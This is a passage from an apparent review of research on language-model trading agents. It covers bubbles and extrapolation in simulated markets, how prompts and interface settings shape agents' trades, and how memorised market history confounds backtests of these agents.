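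The agents also forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead. Ouyang and Sui regressed the forecast returns on past returns and found that agents extrapolate. If the price had just risen by 10%, the ten-round forecast was 4.4 percentage points higher. An equal rise one round earlier added 3.8 points, two rounds earlier added 1.2, and three rounds earlier subtracted 0.8. Ouyang and Sui compare this decline to human memory, but it may partly reflect the prompt, which includes only the last three prices and therefore only two returns. The sharpest drop comes after the second return. The prompt may not be the whole explanation, because the decline is more gradual in shorter forecasts and agents can carry older prices forward in their notes.

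It is also unclear how much of the extrapolation is a mistake. The agents earn a bonus for predicting the market price, which can differ from 14. If prices trend during a bubble, an accurate forecaster will expect recent rises to continue. To show a bias, we would need to regress the returns that followed on past returns and compare that slope with the forecasts' slope. The regressions also pool all the models. A market that stays at 14 has no past returns to extrapolate, so the slopes come mostly from the models that produced bubbles.

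Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, avoided this problem by using artificial prices that follow a random walk. They measured extrapolation as θ in

forecast = average return + θ · (latest return − average return)

An accurate forecaster would have a θ of zero here. Across four models, θ was 0.44 even when the prompt described a rational, analytical investor, compared with 0.60 in the human benchmark. The models therefore extrapolated even though their inputs contained no trend.

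Ouyang and Sui's other main finding is the *disposition effect*, the tendency of investors to sell winners too early and hold on to losers. Agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price, or 3.3 points after controlling for their forecasts. But Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the four initial shares at 14. An agent that has bought no other shares therefore has a gain whenever the price is above 14, which is also when a trader who knows that shares are worth 14 has good reason to sell. Some of the effect could be a measurement artefact. Yee and Koh, who used a different measure, found almost no disposition effect in their models.

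The size of the bubbles varied widely between models. The table gives the mean squared difference between the market price and 14, along with results from *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), which used nearly the same market with 30 rounds.

| Traders | Ouyang and Sui | Henning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.46 | 0.54 |
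| GPT-4o | 27.60 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 105.99 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.83 | – |
| Grok-2 | – | 17.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 26.37 |
| Humans (average price) | – | 429.80 |

An error of 113.83 means prices were typically about 11 units from a value of 14. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models mostly trade like a textbook investor and should not be used in place of human traders. But Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced bubbles, and so did one of three markets that mixed six models.

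Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are the most informative models because they appear in both studies. For each, the error was about 35 times as large in Ouyang and Sui's markets. The two teams may have used different versions under the same name, and each ran a limited number of markets. If the versions were the same, so were A and D, and the difference must come from the prompt, other details of the setting, or chance. A researcher who saw only one of the studies could easily have treated its result as a property of the model.

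### Interaction, prompts and model families

Ouyang and Sui suspect that the models learned investors' habits from human text, which includes finance textbooks and accounts of Smith's experiments. They don't claim to settle whether the agents merely reproduce such text, but they give three reasons to think the agents do more than that.

Patterns that exist only at the level of the market are weak evidence that the agents did not copy their behavior from training data. When bids exceeded offers, the price tended to rise in the next round, and trading volume was higher when the agents' forecasts differed more. No single agent could have copied these patterns into its output, but agents that copied everything they did could still produce them together. Suppose every trader follows a rule from a book and offers the last price plus half of the last price change. Each price change will then be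 half the previous one, apart from noise, and the market will show momentum that is not written in any trader's rule. The link between disagreement and volume is also weak evidence, because a trade requires one agent to bid at least as much as another asks, so agents with different forecasts will tend to trade more wherever the forecasts came from.

Another reason is that the agents respond to instructions. Ouyang and Sui wrote prompts to strengthen or weaken each of 20 habits. The average price appears to have been 16.96 without these prompts, 22.28 when a prompt told agents to chase momentum, and 15.44 when a prompt told them not to. Only four of the 20 strengthening prompts clearly raised prices, so the agents did not respond to every instruction by bidding more.

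Responses like these show that the behaviour depends on X, but not where it came from. A model that learned about momentum traders from books could imitate one on request, and so could a model that had worked out the strategy for itself. Yee and Koh raised θ from 0.44 to 0.88 by describing an investor who believes in trends. Describing a loss-averse investor raised the weight on losses relative to gains from 1.12 to 3.00, above their human benchmark of 2.25. Because a prompt can push a habit past the human level, the strength of a prompted habit is a poor guide to what the model absorbed from human data.

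Ouyang and Sui also argue that a template common to all language models would have produced similar bubbles in every model family, whereas the families differed. This is evidence against a universal template, but the families differ in training data as well as architecture, and models that reproduce different texts should behave differently. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 have the same number of parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the difference between them, though training data or later finetuning could. Swapping finetuning data between models, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases, would help to separate these two explanations, but it requires access to the weights.

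A different task can reverse the apparent preference. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks, with every argument predicting a 5% price move. When the arguments set momentum against a contrarian strategy, which bets on reversal, most models favoured the contrarian side. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, in which models extrapolated trends, because a model can choose a contrarian argument in words and still continue a trend when it forecasts numbers. Neither result shows that language models favour momentum in general.

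The same study reports a preference for large companies, but its score measures how consistent a model's decisions are, not whether it prefers to buy. The model makes each decision ten times, and the score is the absolute difference between the numbers of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. A stock that the model always sells scores 1, just like one it always buys. Coin flips would score about 0.25 on average. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest companies and 0.67 for the smallest, so its decisions about large companies were more consistent.

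### Sliders and displayed lists

Deployed agents also receive settings and market data from the software around them. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed two systems their own laboratory had built. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days. In the second, several hundred agents traded perpetual futures (contracts without an expiry date) between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Users could write a strategy in words and set five sliders, including one for risk.

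In the second system, each step on the risk slider raised leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, by 0.425. Leverage did not change with market volatility. When Barton and colleagues divided positions into six groups by volatility, the median leverage was 5 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. The trading system of Lim and colleagues uses a formula that shrinks positions in volatile markets. The second system's software has no such rule, and its language model did not make the adjustment itself.

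The software also showed each agent a list of the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. Agents chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often (95% interval 1.49 to 2.06) as the fourth, which was just off the list. This is good evidence that the display itself affects choices, because the third- and fourth-biggest risers are otherwise much alike.

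The list could easily make agents look like momentum traders. They bought or sold assets that had gained more than 0.75% in the past hour 2.46 times as often as expected from the availability of such assets. An analyst who saw only the trades might conclude that the model had learned from its training data to favor recent gainers. The list can't fully explain this preference, because it also shows losers that the agents could have picked. Hiding the gainers, or replacing them with random assets, would show how much of the preference remains.

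Barton and colleagues conclude that sliders, lists and order mechanics determine behaviour more than anything in the strategy text, though their own results qualify this. When users named a level of leverage in the text, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. In the first system, the activity slider limited the text's effect, but in the second, the text often overrode the slider for trading frequency. An instruction's effect may depend on how specific it is and whether the software enforces it.

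The record also can't show that the choice of model is unimportant. The first system used a single model, and on one day in July, 86 of the second system's 91 active agents used the same one. A factor that hardly varies can't explain differences between agents, however much it affects all of them. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But the choices were about as good as random ones, so equal scores don't imply similar behaviour. When they repeated the same situation and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%.

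### Remembered market history

Unlike a simulated market, a real market has a history that a language model may have memorized. The training data of a model trained on text up to 2023 may include what a stock did in 2019, so the model can do well in a test on 2019 data without forecasting. A model that has memorized the returns will reproduce whatever momentum or reversal the market had, even if it has no rule for either, just as a network that has fitted its training returns exactly would.

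In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it the name and date of each but no data to forecast from. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, a date called its *cutoff*.

| What GPT-4o had to state | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
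| Month and year of a day's front-page headlines, correct | 90% | 21% |

When the researchers supplied the previous two closing prices, the error for the S&P 500 after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% before it. The similarity is not very informative, because repeating yesterday's price also gives a small error. The direction of the move is a better test, and GPT-4o got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after.

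Telling a model to ignore information after a given date does not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those after. They also prove that even a fall in accuracy would not show that the forecasts were free of later information. A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the information, or it may have the information and be imitating a forecaster without it. Without further assumptions, the outputs are compatible with any forecast that a model trained only on earlier text might have made.

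Testing on events after the cutoff removes this problem but leaves little data. With 17 monthly observations, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 50% could easily go undetected. Because market conditions also change, *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) warns that a decline after the cutoff does not by itself establish memorisation. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model traders fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff, though some of that fall could come from a harder market.

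Forecasts made in real time give a cleaner test. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard benchmarks when it was prompted as if the date were in the past. But its forecasts of inflation figures that were not yet known were mostly inaccurate and out of date.

### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can also try to block recall by removing company names and dates from the input, but a model may still identify the company from the remaining text. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. From remarks about delayed shipments and a large order, it also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen as the source of one call, along with its quarter and year. Even when a model doesn't identify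 the company, it may recognise the industry or the economic conditions of the time.

Hiding company names also removes legitimate knowledge and changes the task. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a model that could see a stock's ticker, its trading code, described the stock as a "defensive blue-chip" and increased its position. Given the same numbers without tickers, it declined to trade in all 25 test settings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which removing company names from headlines improved returns even within the training period, apparently because general knowledge about the companies had distracted the model. A gap between named and anonymous results therefore combines the effects of memory, general knowledge and distraction.

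*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) combined both controls by running agents on the same events with and without company names, before and after each model's cutoff. Both versions face the same market, so a change in market conditions alone is less likely to explain a change in the gap between them. Around earnings announcements, the named version had an advantage before the cutoff, but afterwards it earned 0.22 percentage points less per announcement than the anonymous one (the interval for the difference runs from −0.45 to just above zero). Given only the ticker and dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after. These results fit memory well. But when some of the agents had to choose among stocks that had fallen on bad news, the advantage of names did not shrink after the cutoff, so that advantage may have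 come from general knowledge about the companies.

In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) hid all identifiers from four language-model agents and fed the agents' scores and reasoning to a separately trained trading system. The system reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 over the first seven months of 2025, though it did less well in steadily rising markets. The profit evidently did not require visible names, but the result does not show how much of it came from the language models and how much from the trading system.

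### Models trained only on earlier text

The most direct control is a model trained only on text from before the period it predicts. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by the end of that year. To check for leaks of later information, they tested whether the ChronoBERT versions could name the winners of American presidential elections. None correctly named a new president before that person's first election.

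They then used the models to forecast next-day stock returns from news. A language model converted each day's headlines about a company into a vector, and a ridge regression fitted to earlier months turned the vector into a forecast. Between 2008 and July 2023, buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorting the tenth with the lowest gave these results before trading costs.

| Language model | Parameters | Sharpe ratio |
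|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT, latest version available at the time | 149 million | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT, latest version available at the time | 124 million | 4.48 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on text up to 2023 | 8 billion | 4.90 |

The difference between ChronoBERT and Llama was not statistically significant (p = 0.315), and He and colleagues concluded that knowledge of the future adds little in this task. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because Llama also differs from ChronoBERT in size and design. The comparison within each series is more convincing. When the researchers applied every yearly version to the whole period, the later ones did about as well as the earlier ones, although the later versions' training data covered many of the events.

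This result may not carry over to agents that forecast directly. In He and colleagues' test, a separate regression predicted returns from the language model's vectors, so the model had little opportunity to reproduce a memorised outcome. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues did find traces of memorised inflation and unemployment figures in such vectors, so memorisation could still affect this method. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that follow instructions, so prompted forecasts can be tested too. These models are much weaker than current ones, so a gap in performance between the two could reflect ability as well as memory.

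Limiting the date of the training text also does not show where the behaviour in Ouyang and Sui's markets came from. A model trained only on text written before 2000 would have no data on later prices, but its training text could still include accounts of the disposition effect, which researchers described in 1985, and of Smith's bubbles. Testing whether the agents copy such accounts would require a model trained on text without them. Even that test might not be enough, because ordinary stories about investors can show the same habits without naming them.
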